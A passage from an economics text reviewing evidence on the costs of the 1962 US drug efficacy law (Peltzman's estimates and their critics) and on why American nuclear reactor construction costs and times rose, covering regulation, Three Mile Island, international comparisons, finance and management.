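If many drugs from before 1962 were poor, demand for them should have fallen as buyers found out, and fallen faster than demand for drugs that had passed the FDA's efficacy test. Peltzman allowed four years for buyers to learn. The new chemical entities (NCEs) of 1960–62 had 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch, while their price fell from 1.41 to 1.33 times that of older drugs. The share of the 1964–66 NCEs fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percent at about the same price.

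None of these changes was statistically significant, but Peltzman gave the law the benefit of the doubt and counted the small difference between the two groups as waste the law had prevented. That waste came to $0.4 million in the first year for one year's new drugs, compared with a true surplus of $43 million.

To value the missing drugs, he estimated how the market share of new drugs varied with their relative price across 58 observations of drug categories. The NCEs introduced in one year gave buyers a surplus of about $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it. Patients lose the $42 million difference every year that they would have used the missing drugs, and at a 10 percent discount rate that loss has a present value of $420 million. Each further year of missing drugs adds another loss of the same size.

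Peltzman put the figure at $300 million to $400 million after allowing for waste and the limited life of a drug. He added about $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost slightly more. After subtracting the savings on ineffective drugs, he concluded that the law was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

The size of that tax depends heavily on how readily buyers would switch to older drugs, which Peltzman could not estimate precisely from his data. When he used price to predict market share, a 1 percent price rise cut the share by 0.7 percent. When he used market share to predict price, the implied response was ten times as large. He took the midpoint of the two sets of estimates. When he did not weight the categories by size, the estimated loss was about a third smaller. He said his estimates showed only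 orders of magnitude.

Peltzman also had to explain why demand for new drugs was lower after 1962. He attributed this to the law, which limited what firms could tell doctors and left fewer new drugs for them to hear about. But if thalidomide had made doctors wary of new drugs, as Lebergott argued, that would also have lowered demand, and Peltzman's method would count the effect as a cost of the law.

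The calculation leaves out safety. Peltzman separately weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major advances, an attempt Seidman calls highly speculative. Peltzman thought the law had so far neither made drugs noticeably safer nor blocked an extraordinary advance, and that Americans would probably be better off accepting a greater risk of another thalidomide to get new drugs sooner. An FDA witness objected that nobody knew what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs.

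### Checks against expert opinion

Senator Nelson objected that sales show what doctors prescribe but are weak evidence of what works. He cited a drug that doctors often prescribed but that most experts thought they should hardly ever use. Peltzman had tried to answer this objection by looking at three groups that buy or evaluate drugs and should know more than the average doctor.

Many large hospitals buy most of their drugs from a list that a specialised committee draws up. In their first year, the NCEs of 1960–62 took 5.6 percent of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14.0 percent of sales outside hospitals. Within four years the hospital share had doubled to 11.8 percent, while the share outside was 13.6 percent. The first-year gap is what one would expect if the committees had recognised many of the drugs as poor, but the hospitals later came to share the ordinary doctors'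 view. The two groups overlap, however, since many physicians prescribe in both places.

Illinois and California also employed experts to list the drugs that their public assistance programmes would pay for. If the FDA was screening out bad drugs, drugs introduced after 1962 should have been more likely to make these lists. Illinois listed 31 percent of the NCEs from 1946–62 and 27 percent of those from 1964–70. California listed 43 and 29 percent. However, the committees wanted the cheapest effective remedy, which may favour older drugs, and this weakens the evidence.

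The American Medical Association's ratings are the most direct check. Peltzman went through the association's 1971 handbook and marked down every drug it expressed doubt about, even those it recommended for some uses.

| Rating of new chemical entities | Introduced 1960–62 | Introduced 1964–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown to be effective | 8 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| No better than a cheaper drug, or less effective than another | 8 (10%) | 7 (7%) |
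| Effective | 64 (80%) | 85 (90%) |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and Peltzman did not accept it as proof that the law had improved the mix. He also estimated what buyers had wasted on the doubtful drugs: $17.3 million a year before the law and $3.4 million after. If that waste continued forever, preventing it would be worth $139 million for each year's drugs. But sales of the 16 doubtful drugs from 1960–62 were falling, and accounting for that decline reduces the saving to $56 million. Both figures are well below the $300 million to $400 million he thought patients had lost.

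Peltzman overstated his case when he concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law. A quota would have left the proportion of doubtful drugs unchanged, but by his own figures that proportion fell from 20 to just under 10 percent. His better argument is that there was too little waste before 1962 for even a perfect regulator to make up for the loss of new drugs.

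### The Drug Efficacy Study

A much larger review suggests that there was more waste than Peltzman found. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess more than 3,400 drugs that the agency had approved for safety alone since 1938, so that it could apply the efficacy requirement to them. According to the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study*, 180 specialists in 30 panels assessed the drugs using manufacturers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature.

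The panels separately rated each of more than 16,000 claims on drug labels as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective", "ineffective", or ineffective as a fixed combination. The FDA made the final decisions. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051, nearly a third of the total, ineffective, with 167 still undecided.

More claims failed than these totals show, because a product counted as effective if it worked for even one of the uses on its label. The firm then had to drop the others. When the panels finished, Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reported that makers could not support one or more claims for a significant proportion of the drugs.

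A failure rate of nearly a third is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's figure of $0.4 million in waste, or with the 10 percent of new chemical entities (NCEs) that the medical association's handbook did not consider proven. The discrepancy arises partly because Peltzman studied only NCEs. Before 1962, other new products outnumbered NCEs by seven to one and had similar total sales. About four-fifths of these other products were combinations of existing drugs.

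Combination drugs did badly in the review. Five of the panels examined products that mixed antibiotics in fixed proportions, and the final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes a white paper on them. The medical association's handbook also criticized combinations, usually because only one ingredient treated a given symptom. Peltzman thought the money wasted on combinations was too difficult to estimate. He assumed that patients lost nothing when combinations disappeared, which favored the law, but he also left out any money they saved by no longer buying the useless ones.

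The combinations also raise a doubt about Peltzman's test. The non-NCE products that firms launched in 1960–62 had 6.4 percent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and 7.7 percent after four, with no change in price. The rise is within the margin of error, but there is no sign of the fall that should have followed if doctors were finding out that the products were poor. Peltzman took this to mean that doctors had judged them correctly from the start. The panels' verdicts suggest another explanation, that doctors cannot easily tell from their own patients whether a combination works better than its main ingredient, because a patient who recovers after taking two antibiotics might have recovered on one.

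Stable sales show that a drug is good only if its users can tell whether it is. Users evidently could tell for some NCEs, because the 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13 percent of their market share each year. At that rate, a doubtful drug still has about two-thirds of its first-year share three years later.

The review probably overstates the number of useless drugs, though. The official category is "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness", as the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains, and a drug can lack evidence because nobody has tested it properly. The law required the manufacturer to produce the evidence, according to an FDA notice (1996) about Cyclospasmol, a drug for widening blood vessels that the agency had rated "possibly effective" in 1971. The maker of an old drug without a patent had little reason to pay for a new trial. The count also gives a little-used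 drug the same weight as a best-seller, whereas Peltzman's estimate of waste depends on how much people spent.

The benefits of the review came slowly because a firm could keep selling a drug while its case was open. The FDA did not publish a final decision on certain combinations of oestrogen and androgen (female and male sex hormones) until May 2026, and a few cases are still open.

### Trials as a source of knowledge

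Some of the drugs in the review had been on sale for more than 25 years, yet most of their makers had not convincingly established whether they worked. An FDA rule about the review records the panels' view that the evidence was poor. The specialists who assessed heart drugs found no well-designed controlled trials in several categories. This is the best evidence for the argument that the law produced knowledge the market would not have supplied.

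Seidman explains why a market might fail in this way. The doctor chooses the drug, but the patient pays for it and suffers if it does harm. Doctors learn little from experience without a large controlled experiment, and they depend on manufacturers for information they cannot check. In Latin America, where the rules were looser, manufacturers generally promoted their drugs for more uses and disclosed fewer hazards than in the United States.

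Peltzman tested this argument. He accepted that reliable evaluations might be a public good, something people can use without paying for it. An independent laboratory that rated drugs would struggle to charge for its ratings, and doctors would distrust ratings that a drug company had paid for. If the FDA provided reliable evaluations, doctors would value new drugs more highly, and firms might introduce more of them despite the extra cost.

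On a simple average across categories, new chemical entities won 10.7 percent of prescriptions in the year after launch in 1960–62 and 6.4 percent in 1964–69. Their prices relative to older drugs had not risen, so price doesn't explain the fall. Peltzman's figures rule out a large and immediate gain in doctors' confidence, but trust in a new system of certification could take longer to build. The figures also don't measure any benefit from trials that show doctors should stop using an older drug.

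Critics of the law doubt that the FDA's certificate is worth much even now. The Cato Institute article argues that doctors and patients test drugs every day, and that more than one in five American prescriptions are for a use the FDA has not approved. For example, doctors tried the antidepressant Prozac for premenstrual syndrome before its maker tested it and won approval for that use. But Prozac had already been through trials for another use, so these doctors knew its usual doses and side effects. The article also concedes that when a patient gets better, nobody knows whether the drug was responsible, which is why researchers run controlled trials.

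Neither side has estimated the value of the knowledge itself. In the 1970s, an economist on the staff of a federal panel reviewing drug regulation concluded that the evidence did not allow firm judgments about the law's overall effect on consumers.

### Mulligan's return to the question

Mulligan revisited Peltzman's question using two episodes described earlier, generic drugs after 2017 and COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. He found that patients can gain more from cheap generics than they lose from reduced innovation. The 1962 law could likewise have reduced the number of new drugs and still left patients better off. Whether it did depends on the value of what patients gained in return, which is the weakest part of Peltzman's estimate.

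The vaccines show how much can depend on a single product. Peltzman estimated a loss of about $400 million a year in 1970 dollars, or a little under $3 billion in 2020 dollars. Mulligan's trillion-dollar estimate for a half-year delay to the vaccines is several hundred times as large. Peltzman had acknowledged that his method, based on typical drugs, was inadequate for unusually beneficial or harmful ones. The episode supports making decisions quickly more than it supports dropping the proof of efficacy, because the manufacturers ran large randomised trials before the FDA let the public have the vaccines.

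Mulligan also argues that calculations like Peltzman's are incomplete because they ignore what patients do while they wait. Many turn to treatments that the FDA does not control and that may be useless or dangerous. In the example of the three patients, the first one gains $3 a year from the new drug even after learning its true value. If the regulator keeps the drug off the market and he spends $5 on a remedy that does nothing, he is $8 worse off than he would be with the drug. A law meant to stop people wasting money on useless medicines has then made him waste more. The effect should be strongest where no approved treatment exists, as with COVID-19 in early 2020. It was probably weaker for the antibiotics and sedatives of the 1960s, since doctors could prescribe older approved drugs instead.

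## Reactor costs, building times and orders

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 nuclear reactors between 1953 and 1978, and none in the next 25 years. They cancelled 124 of the 259. These counts come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency.

Economists have had as much trouble separating the effect of safety rules on the decline of nuclear power from other causes as they had separating the effect of the 1962 law on the decline in new drugs. Demand for electricity, interest rates and the size of reactors all changed in the same years as the reactor rules. The nuclear case should otherwise be the better evidence on safety mandates, because reactor rules had no equivalent of the proof of efficacy required for drugs.

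### Orders and cancellations

The table adds up the EIA's yearly figures by period.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued | Full-power operating licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 1966–70 | 88 | 0 | 59 | 12 |
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 49 | 38 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 41 |

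Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted on 28 March 1979. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973, then fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. From 1975 to 1978, utilities cancelled almost three reactors for every one they ordered. The accident is still the best-known explanation for the collapse. Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, writes that the cost of the plants under construction at the time soared and that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result.

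Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, or 43 percent of all cancellations up to 2003. The pace hardly changed after the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities cancelled 23 reactors in 1977 and 1978, about 11.5 a year, and 48 from 1979 to 1982, or 12 a year.

The accident could still have affected the reactors that utilities had not yet finished. At the end of 1978, 125 reactors without a full-power licence were on order or under construction. Utilities later cancelled 71 of these, finished 51 and left 3 half-built. Without the accident, utilities might have kept some of the 71 and placed a few new orders, but the yearly counts are not enough to determine how many.

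The accident's effect on licensing is clearer. According to the EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months and began to require an approved evacuation plan before licensing a plant. It granted no full-power licences in 1979 and only two in 1980.

### What reactors cost and how long they took

The EIA's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, from the mid-1980s, covers 75 reactors that utilities started building between 1966 and 1977. It converts the reported figures into overnight costs at 1982 prices, so a rise means more labour, materials, land and equipment were used. The table compares what utilities expected when they started building with what happened.

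| Construction began | Reactors | Expected overnight cost, $ per kilowatt | Actual overnight cost, $ per kilowatt | Expected building time, months | Actual building time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
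| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

From the reactors of 1966–67 to those of 1974–75, actual cost rose 3.8-fold and building time rose 45 percent. Utilities raised their forecasts as work went on, but the forecasts always stayed too low. When the reactors of 1968–69 were 90 percent complete, their owners expected them to cost $877 per kilowatt, but they cost $1,062.

The last row is misleading because the EIA included only reactors that utilities expected to have running by the end of 1986. A reactor begun in 1977 could enter the sample only if it was expected to take less than ten years, which excluded the slow and expensive ones. The analysts suggested that industry learning might explain why building times fell for later reactors, but warned that the late groups might not be typical.

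Total cost, including interest and price increases during construction, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the first group to about $3,100 for reactors begun eight years later. Overnight cost accounted for about three-quarters of that increase, which fits poorly with Golay and Saragossi's view that interest was the main cause. They also thought that the real cost without interest seemed to have stabilised for plants that came on line after 1973.

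The claim that costs had stabilised does not fit the EIA's figures. The reactors of 1966–67 came on line in 1974 on average and those of 1968–69 in late 1977, and the second group cost 70 percent more, excluding interest. The view that interest was the main cause is better supported if it refers to the prices utilities reported at the time, which included inflation. The EIA found that time-related charges caused much of the rise in those prices.

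### Measuring how strict the rules were

Estimating how much of this the rules caused requires a measure of how strict they were. Golay and Saragossi's estimate that the NRC caused half of construction delay relied on a survey of utilities, which had a reason to blame the regulator. The estimate also depends on the planned schedule used to measure delay. The reactors of 1968–69 took 52 months longer than their owners had planned, probably in part because the plans were too optimistic.

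Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) is the most influential of the early studies. Komanoff was an energy analyst who had spent years documenting the worsening economics of nuclear power, and he had spoken at an anti-nuclear rally at the Capitol six weeks after Three Mile Island, as he recalls in *Nuclear Power* (2026). Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites his finding that the number of federal regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to design and build a plant, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many of the guides applied to plants already under construction, and some forced builders to tear out finished work.

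The number of guides rose nearly sevenfold in seven years, which leaves little doubt that the regulator was asking for more. But the count is a poor measure of how much more, because it gives a minor guide on paperwork the same weight as one that makes a builder reroute the cables of a half-finished plant.

Coal-fired power stations offer a better comparison. Their builders faced the same inflation, interest rates and labour market, so coal can do for reactors roughly what Britain did for drugs. Multinational Monitor (1986) summarises three studies that used the costs of completed plants:

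- A Harvard–MIT team led by Irvin Bupp found in 1974–75 that the capital cost of nuclear plants had grown two to three times faster than that of coal plants since the late 1960s.
- William Mooz of the Rand Corporation found that real reactor costs kept rising just as sharply in the second half of the 1970s.
- The third study, from 1979 to 1981, appears to be Komanoff's own. It found that a nuclear plant cost about the same as a coal plant at the start of the 1970s and over 1.5 times as much at the end.

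The last of these comparisons includes the expensive pollution controls on the later coal plants. Because other new rules had also raised the cost of coal plants, the figure of 1.5 probably understates how much all regulation added to the cost of a reactor. It could also overstate the effect of the nuclear rules, since reactors were changing faster than coal plants for reasons unrelated to regulation.

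Doan Phung, in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, objected that critics of nuclear power were ignoring costs that were rising throughout the economy. That is a fair objection to citing the raw trend in reactor costs, but a weak one to comparing reactors with coal plants, which faced the same rising costs. Phung also doubted that Komanoff's model took enough account of politics.

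*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), a working paper, compares American jurisdictions and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where people and policies were more pro-environmental, while coal plants did not. Federal rules were the same everywhere, which suggests that local opposition added to the cost. The sample of coal plants is small, and the author had no direct measure of opposition and calls the evidence only suggestive.

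For their statistical model, the EIA's analysts tried two numerical measures of regulation from earlier studies, a weighted count of regulations and the total capacity of the nuclear industry. Neither predicted costs or building times better than the passage of time did, because both rose almost every year. The analysts instead used the date when construction started, reasoning that the rules in force then did most to shape the design.

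With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose about 9 percent for each later year of construction start, and a reactor that took 1 percent longer to build cost 1.2 percent more. These two estimates account for most of the increase in the table. Eight years at 9 percent multiplies the cost by 2.0, and the 45 percent rise in building times multiplies it by another 1.6 (1.45 to the power of 1.2). Together they give a factor of 3.1, compared with the actual 3.8.

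The start date reflects everything that changed steadily from 1966 to 1977, so the 2.0 may include more than the effect of the rules. The EIA attributed it to the rules, qualified with "presumably". Industry experience should have lowered costs, which would make the estimate of the rules' effect too small, while declining productivity or growing local opposition would make it too large.

The factor of 1.6 also reflects several causes. Longer projects are subject to more new requirements, but they may also be badly run, and workers lose morale when nothing gets finished. The analysts used building time as a stand-in for all of these and warned that shortening it would not by itself lower costs.

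In a later study, *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, Canterbery, Reading and Johnson sought to estimate a reasonable cost for a standardised reactor. Their model includes the cumulative number of NRC regulations, the builder's experience and the project's duration. They kept duration separate to avoid blaming the NRC for delays caused by builders redoing poor work. They also argued that costs caused by stricter rules are not waste, since the rules make a utility pay for risks that it would otherwise impose on its neighbours.

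A critic objected in a published comment on *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* that the model did not account for the structure of the data, which pool different numbers of plants from different years. The usual remedy is to give each year its own cost level (a fixed effect), so that the model compares plants only with others from the same year. When the critic did this, the count of regulations became perfectly correlated with time.

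All the plants of one year face the same number of rules, so the model cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of other changes between years. Suppose that three reactors belong to a year when 50 rules are in force, and four to a year when 80 are. If the second group costs more on average, the difference could be due to the 30 extra rules or to anything else that changed between those years. Comparing reactors within either group does not help, because the number of rules does not vary there. The critic concluded that this removed one of the paper's main contributions, the link between NRC rules and cost.

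The objection applies to every study that uses a national count of rules, including any built on Komanoff's, but it doesn't show that the rules added little to costs. Baily's variable for the 1962 law has the same weakness. Economists who study drugs avoided it by comparing groups of products or firms that the rules affected differently. For reactors, the closest equivalent is to compare plants that had reached different stages when the rules changed.

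### The seven-country study and its critics

Reactors were at very different stages when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, used the accident's date to mark the change in regulation. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built.

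For the United States, they found that reactors under construction in March 1979 and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke argues that the difference must reflect physical rework and redesign, since overnight cost excludes interest. According to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, of the 51 reactors finished after the accident, those that already had operating licences cost $1,800 to $3,000 per kilowatt, another 38 cost $3,000 to $6,000, and 10 cost $6,000 to $11,000.

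One would expect this pattern if the accident led to expensive new requirements, because a nearly complete plant had less left to change. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because sorting reactors by when they were finished puts the slow ones in the later group, and slow reactors cost more. Suppose two utilities begin identical reactors in January 1972, and one takes six years and the other nine. The first is complete before the accident and the second after it, so the later group takes 50 percent longer even if the accident changed nothing. At the EIA's rate, the nine-year reactor would cost about 60 percent more.

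Grouping reactors by when construction started avoids this problem. In the EIA's table, the largest percentage increase in cost from one group to the next is the 70 percent rise between 1966–67 and 1968–69, and most of the reactors in both groups were probably complete before the accident. Costs kept rising for the groups still under construction in 1979, so the accident may well have added to an already steep trend, but it is unlikely to have multiplied costs by 2.8.

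Lovering and colleagues' main claim was about other countries, where costs had risen much less.

| Country | Overnight cost after inflation, as Reason summarises the study |
|---|---|
| United States | Fell until the mid-1960s, then rose more than sixfold |
| France, West Germany, Canada | Fell in the 1960s, then roughly doubled |
| Japan | Doubled in the 1970s, then stayed flat for 30 years |
| India | Rose 150 percent from 1976 to 1990, then fell 10 percent |
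| South Korea | Fell 50 percent from 1972 |

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), who had written earlier studies of American and French costs, accused the paper of cherry-picking and said that its own data did not support the conclusion.

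Overnight costs leave out interest. The omission matters a great deal to an investor but less for judging whether rules raised costs, because interest and other time-related charges accounted for only about a quarter of the real increase in the EIA's figures. Adding interest would steepen the cost trend in countries where building times grew.

Koomey and colleagues also objected to the starting point, arguing that the early reactors Lovering and colleagues included reveal little about 1,000-megawatt reactors after 1970. These were demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, often of a few tens of megawatts, and the "turnkey" reactors that manufacturers sold as finished plants from 1964 to 1967. Turnkey prices may also be lower than what the manufacturers spent. If so, the low point in American costs was artificial, and the sixfold rise measured from it overstates the increase.

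The critics' third objection was to the French data, which came from the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office. Koomey and colleagues say that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, and that the overnight cost of the French reactors should have been €83 billion instead of €73 billion. Adding all the interest that the French utility reported brings the total to €106 billion. The correction raises the overnight cost by about 14 percent, far too little to turn a doubling into a sixfold rise unless most of the missing money belonged to the later reactors.

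Their last objection is the strongest. In the modern era, from the 1970s on, costs rose in almost every country in the study. Only South Korea's seem to have fallen, and those figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. Koomey and colleagues add that reactors have larger and more frequent cost overruns than other large power projects, and refer to a separate rejoinder by Gilbert and co-authors in the same issue of the journal.

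Both sides agree that costs rose much more steeply in the United States than elsewhere. Koomey and colleagues also accept that Three Mile Island raised costs, through both new requirements and longer construction. They object to blaming the accident alone, since 40 percent of cancellations came before it, a share that roughly matches the EIA's counts.

### France and South Korea

France built 58 reactors between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. Komanoff studied them in 2010 and found that the real cost per kilowatt rose by 3 to 4 percent a year, although building many identical units at once reduced the cost substantially. Pielke reports that the 900-megawatt reactors of the first series usually took 65 to 90 months each to build, and that costs rose modestly within the series but jumped when the state utility moved to a larger, more complex design.

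France can serve as a rough comparison for the United States, as Britain did for Grabowski and colleagues. At the French rate of 3.5 percent a year, costs would rise by a factor of 1.3 in eight years, whereas the American cost rose by a factor of 3.8. If American costs would otherwise have followed the French trend, factors specific to the United States multiplied them by about 2.9.

American regulation is one possible explanation for the American figure of 2.9. Another is that dozens of American utilities bought reactors from four manufacturers and almost every plant was different, while a single French utility bought three standard designs. Pielke cites research by Berthélemy and Escobar-Rangel which found that builders learn from repeating the same design with the same firm, and that little of what they learn spreads through the industry. France also regulated its reactors, so the comparison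 cannot measure the effect of having safety rules at all. If French rules raised costs too, the French figure of 1.3 already includes some of the effect of regulation.

South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The two reactors begun in 1997 cost about half as much, $1,690 per kilowatt. The country had adopted a single standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Its newer, larger reactors cost more, at $1,762 to $2,061 per kilowatt, and took 72 to 79 months to build, compared with 50 to 58 months for their predecessors. Pielke attributes some of that delay to a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts.

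If the Korean figures are accurate, a country can regulate reactors and still build them more cheaply each time. But neither Lovering and colleagues nor Pielke measures how strict regulation was in any country, so low costs could result from stable rules, lenient rules or a good builder. The certification scandal is a reason not to assume that Korean oversight was as demanding as American oversight.

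The low-cost programmes all repeated a design. Repeating a design is much easier when requirements stay the same during construction, and in the United States they often changed. Pielke therefore lists backfits as the best-documented cause of American costs and recommends that the NRC find a substantial hazard before it orders changes to a plant under construction.

A country's reactor costs can also change for reasons unrelated to safety rules. In China they fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 with French technology to about $1,300 for the newest designs. Pielke cites research attributing most of this drop to Chinese components that cost half as much as imported ones.

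### Demand and finance

Utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, after spending about $10 billion on them, according to a 1983 EIA study. They attributed about half of the cancellations at least partly to lower forecasts of electricity demand. Trouble raising money was a reason for 44, and the only reason for 5 of those. Utilities also cited changing regulations, licensing delays and uncertainty about future standards for 37, but never as the only reason. Competing sources of power had become cheaper than 18 of the reactors, and state authorities refused to certify 6.

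These answers do not clearly separate regulatory from economic causes. If backfits raised the cost of a reactor until coal became cheaper, the utility might have reported that the economics had changed and never mentioned the regulator. The EIA similarly noted that regulation was not enough on its own to justify a cancellation but could lead to one by lengthening schedules and raising costs. But blaming federal regulators was also more comfortable for a utility than admitting to a bad forecast.

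The timing suggests that demand and finance caused the first wave of cancellations. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The report attributed this to worsening finances and lower projections of demand. Orders almost stopped in 1975, when 143 guides and the evacuation rules had yet to be issued.

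Slow demand should have hurt every kind of power station, though. After 1972, utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity but only 39 fossil-fuel units, with about 23,000 megawatts. A reactor is the obvious plant to cancel when money is short because it costs more, takes longer to build and has the least predictable final price, and regulation contributed to all three. The EIA also doubted that lower demand forecasts were always a sufficient reason to cancel, because a utility could often have postponed the plant and many of the cancelled reactors would have saved money by replacing oil and gas.

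Interest rates explain little of the rise in reactors' real cost before 1981. High rates made unfinished plants very expensive in the dollars of the day, but prices were also rising quickly. The real rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, so inflation reduced the real value of the debt faster than interest added to it. Real rates rose after 1981 and mainly affected reactors begun in the mid-1970s that were still incomplete.

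Privately owned utilities raised 30 percent of their new capital from outside investors in the early 1960s and more than half by the early 1980s. Regulators let utilities count an allowance for the money tied up in unfinished plants as earnings, though it brought in no cash. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter from a congressional study of nuclear power, shows this allowance growing as a share of utilities' earnings while the cash share fell. A company could therefore report a profit and still be unable to pay its builders. Share prices had often fallen below book value, so issuing new shares diluted the existing ones, and managers had good reason to stop building.

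### Larger reactors and weaker management

Reactors grew from 600 to 800 megawatts in the mid-1960s to about 1,000 after 1970, before anyone had much experience running the smaller ones. Utilities expected larger plants to cost less per kilowatt. The EIA found that a reactor 25 percent larger would have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. But it took 18 percent longer, and the longer schedule was associated with 22 percent higher costs. Together, these effects made the cost per kilowatt about 7 percent higher (0.88 × 1.22 = 1.07).

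Size alone explains very little of a 3.8-fold rise. It may have mattered more indirectly, because regulators have more reason to ask for changes when nobody has run a reactor of that size. Arnulf Grubler, a critic of the seven-country study, has argued that reactors in both France and the United States became more expensive because each generation was larger and more complex. Lovering and colleagues respond by citing Japan and South Korea, where builders improved a stable design in small steps.

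Costs were rising before most of the new rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an AEC report that nuclear plants had become 15 to 20 percent more expensive in the year to March 1968. Some of the causes, such as wages and materials, affected every kind of power station. Three years later, in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court made the AEC consider the environmental effects of each reactor. The ruling forced new requirements, including backfits, on 88 reactors then seeking permits, under construction or awaiting licences.

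The strongest evidence that weak management raised costs comes from comparing utilities that faced the same federal rules. In the EIA's analysis, utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside contractor. Their costs also fell with experience, while an outside contractor's experience made no difference to cost. Selection may explain some of the gap, because a utility that took on the job was probably already good at building power stations. Even so, a 35 percent saving is large compared with any that the studies attribute to size.

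Komanoff now puts more weight on management too. He has come to support new reactors, and in September 2026 he and James Boucher published a forecast based on the plants of the 1980s. They expect new American reactors to cost $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half what Georgia Power paid for the two it recently completed at its Vogtle plant. They blame the company's management for the difference, and say it also mishandled the first two reactors there in the 1980s.

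The EIA's analysts could not say how much of the rise came from management and how much from changing rules, because both made projects longer. They thought separating the two effects would require a detailed history of each plant, recording why its builders had changed a design or redone finished work.

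## Itemised reactor costs and the licensing process

As a partial substitute for those plant histories, engineers divide the cost of a typical plant into its parts and see which parts grew. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) does this for a plant with a Westinghouse reactor, using a database that the engineering firm United Engineers & Constructors compiled for the Department of Energy. The database describes a generic plant on an imaginary site, at costs typical of the industry in a given year. The reactor and the site stay the same across editions, so a change in cost reflects a change in how the industry built plants.

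### Which costs grew

Eash-Gates and colleagues split the plant's overnight cost into 61 accounts and divided each account's increase by the increase in the total. For example, if the whole plant went from $1,000 to $1,500 per kilowatt and engineering went from $100 to $250, engineering would make up 30 percent of the rise.

Indirect costs, which cover support for the work rather than the plant's own materials, equipment and labour, accounted for 72 percent of the rise in reactor costs from 1976 to 1987. The largest contributors were engineering in the builder's home office, supervisors on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

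Stricter rules would produce this pattern, because they make engineers redo calculations and supervisors document more, but so would poor management. The firm that compiled the database mostly blamed regulation. In the 1988 edition it listed new safety rules, hurried reactions to them, rework as designs changed, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the resulting low morale. But as an engineering firm, it had reason to prefer that explanation, as did the utilities in Golay and Saragossi's survey.

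The same database has separate figures for median and best-performing plants. *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012) reproduces the 1987 labour costs, which the table below groups into four kinds.

| Labour cost, 1987 dollars per kilowatt | Median nuclear plant | Best nuclear plants | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 410 | 170 | 56 |
| Field supervision | 320 | 65 | 50 |
| Craft workers | 440 | 240 | 310 |
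| Other | 340 | 180 | 110 |
| Total | 1,520 | 660 | 520 |

The median plant spent 2.3 times as much on labour as the best plants, and five times as much on supervision. The best plants came within about 27 percent of the cost of a coal plant. All the nuclear plants faced the same federal rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the gap between the median and the best. They could still explain part of it, because a new rule could reach different plants at different stages of construction. *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* attributes the high labour costs to "regulatory turbulence", meaning rules that kept changing.

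### One component, from requirement to cost

Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied one component in detail, the containment, which is the airtight steel and concrete building around a reactor. It keeps radioactive gas in during an accident and shields the reactor from aircraft and other impacts. They chose it because it is the plant's largest safety structure and has a simple shape that they could measure from published drawings.

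They calculated its direct cost per watt by adding up the following amount for each part of the structure:

(V ÷ Q) × (f × p + w ÷ v)

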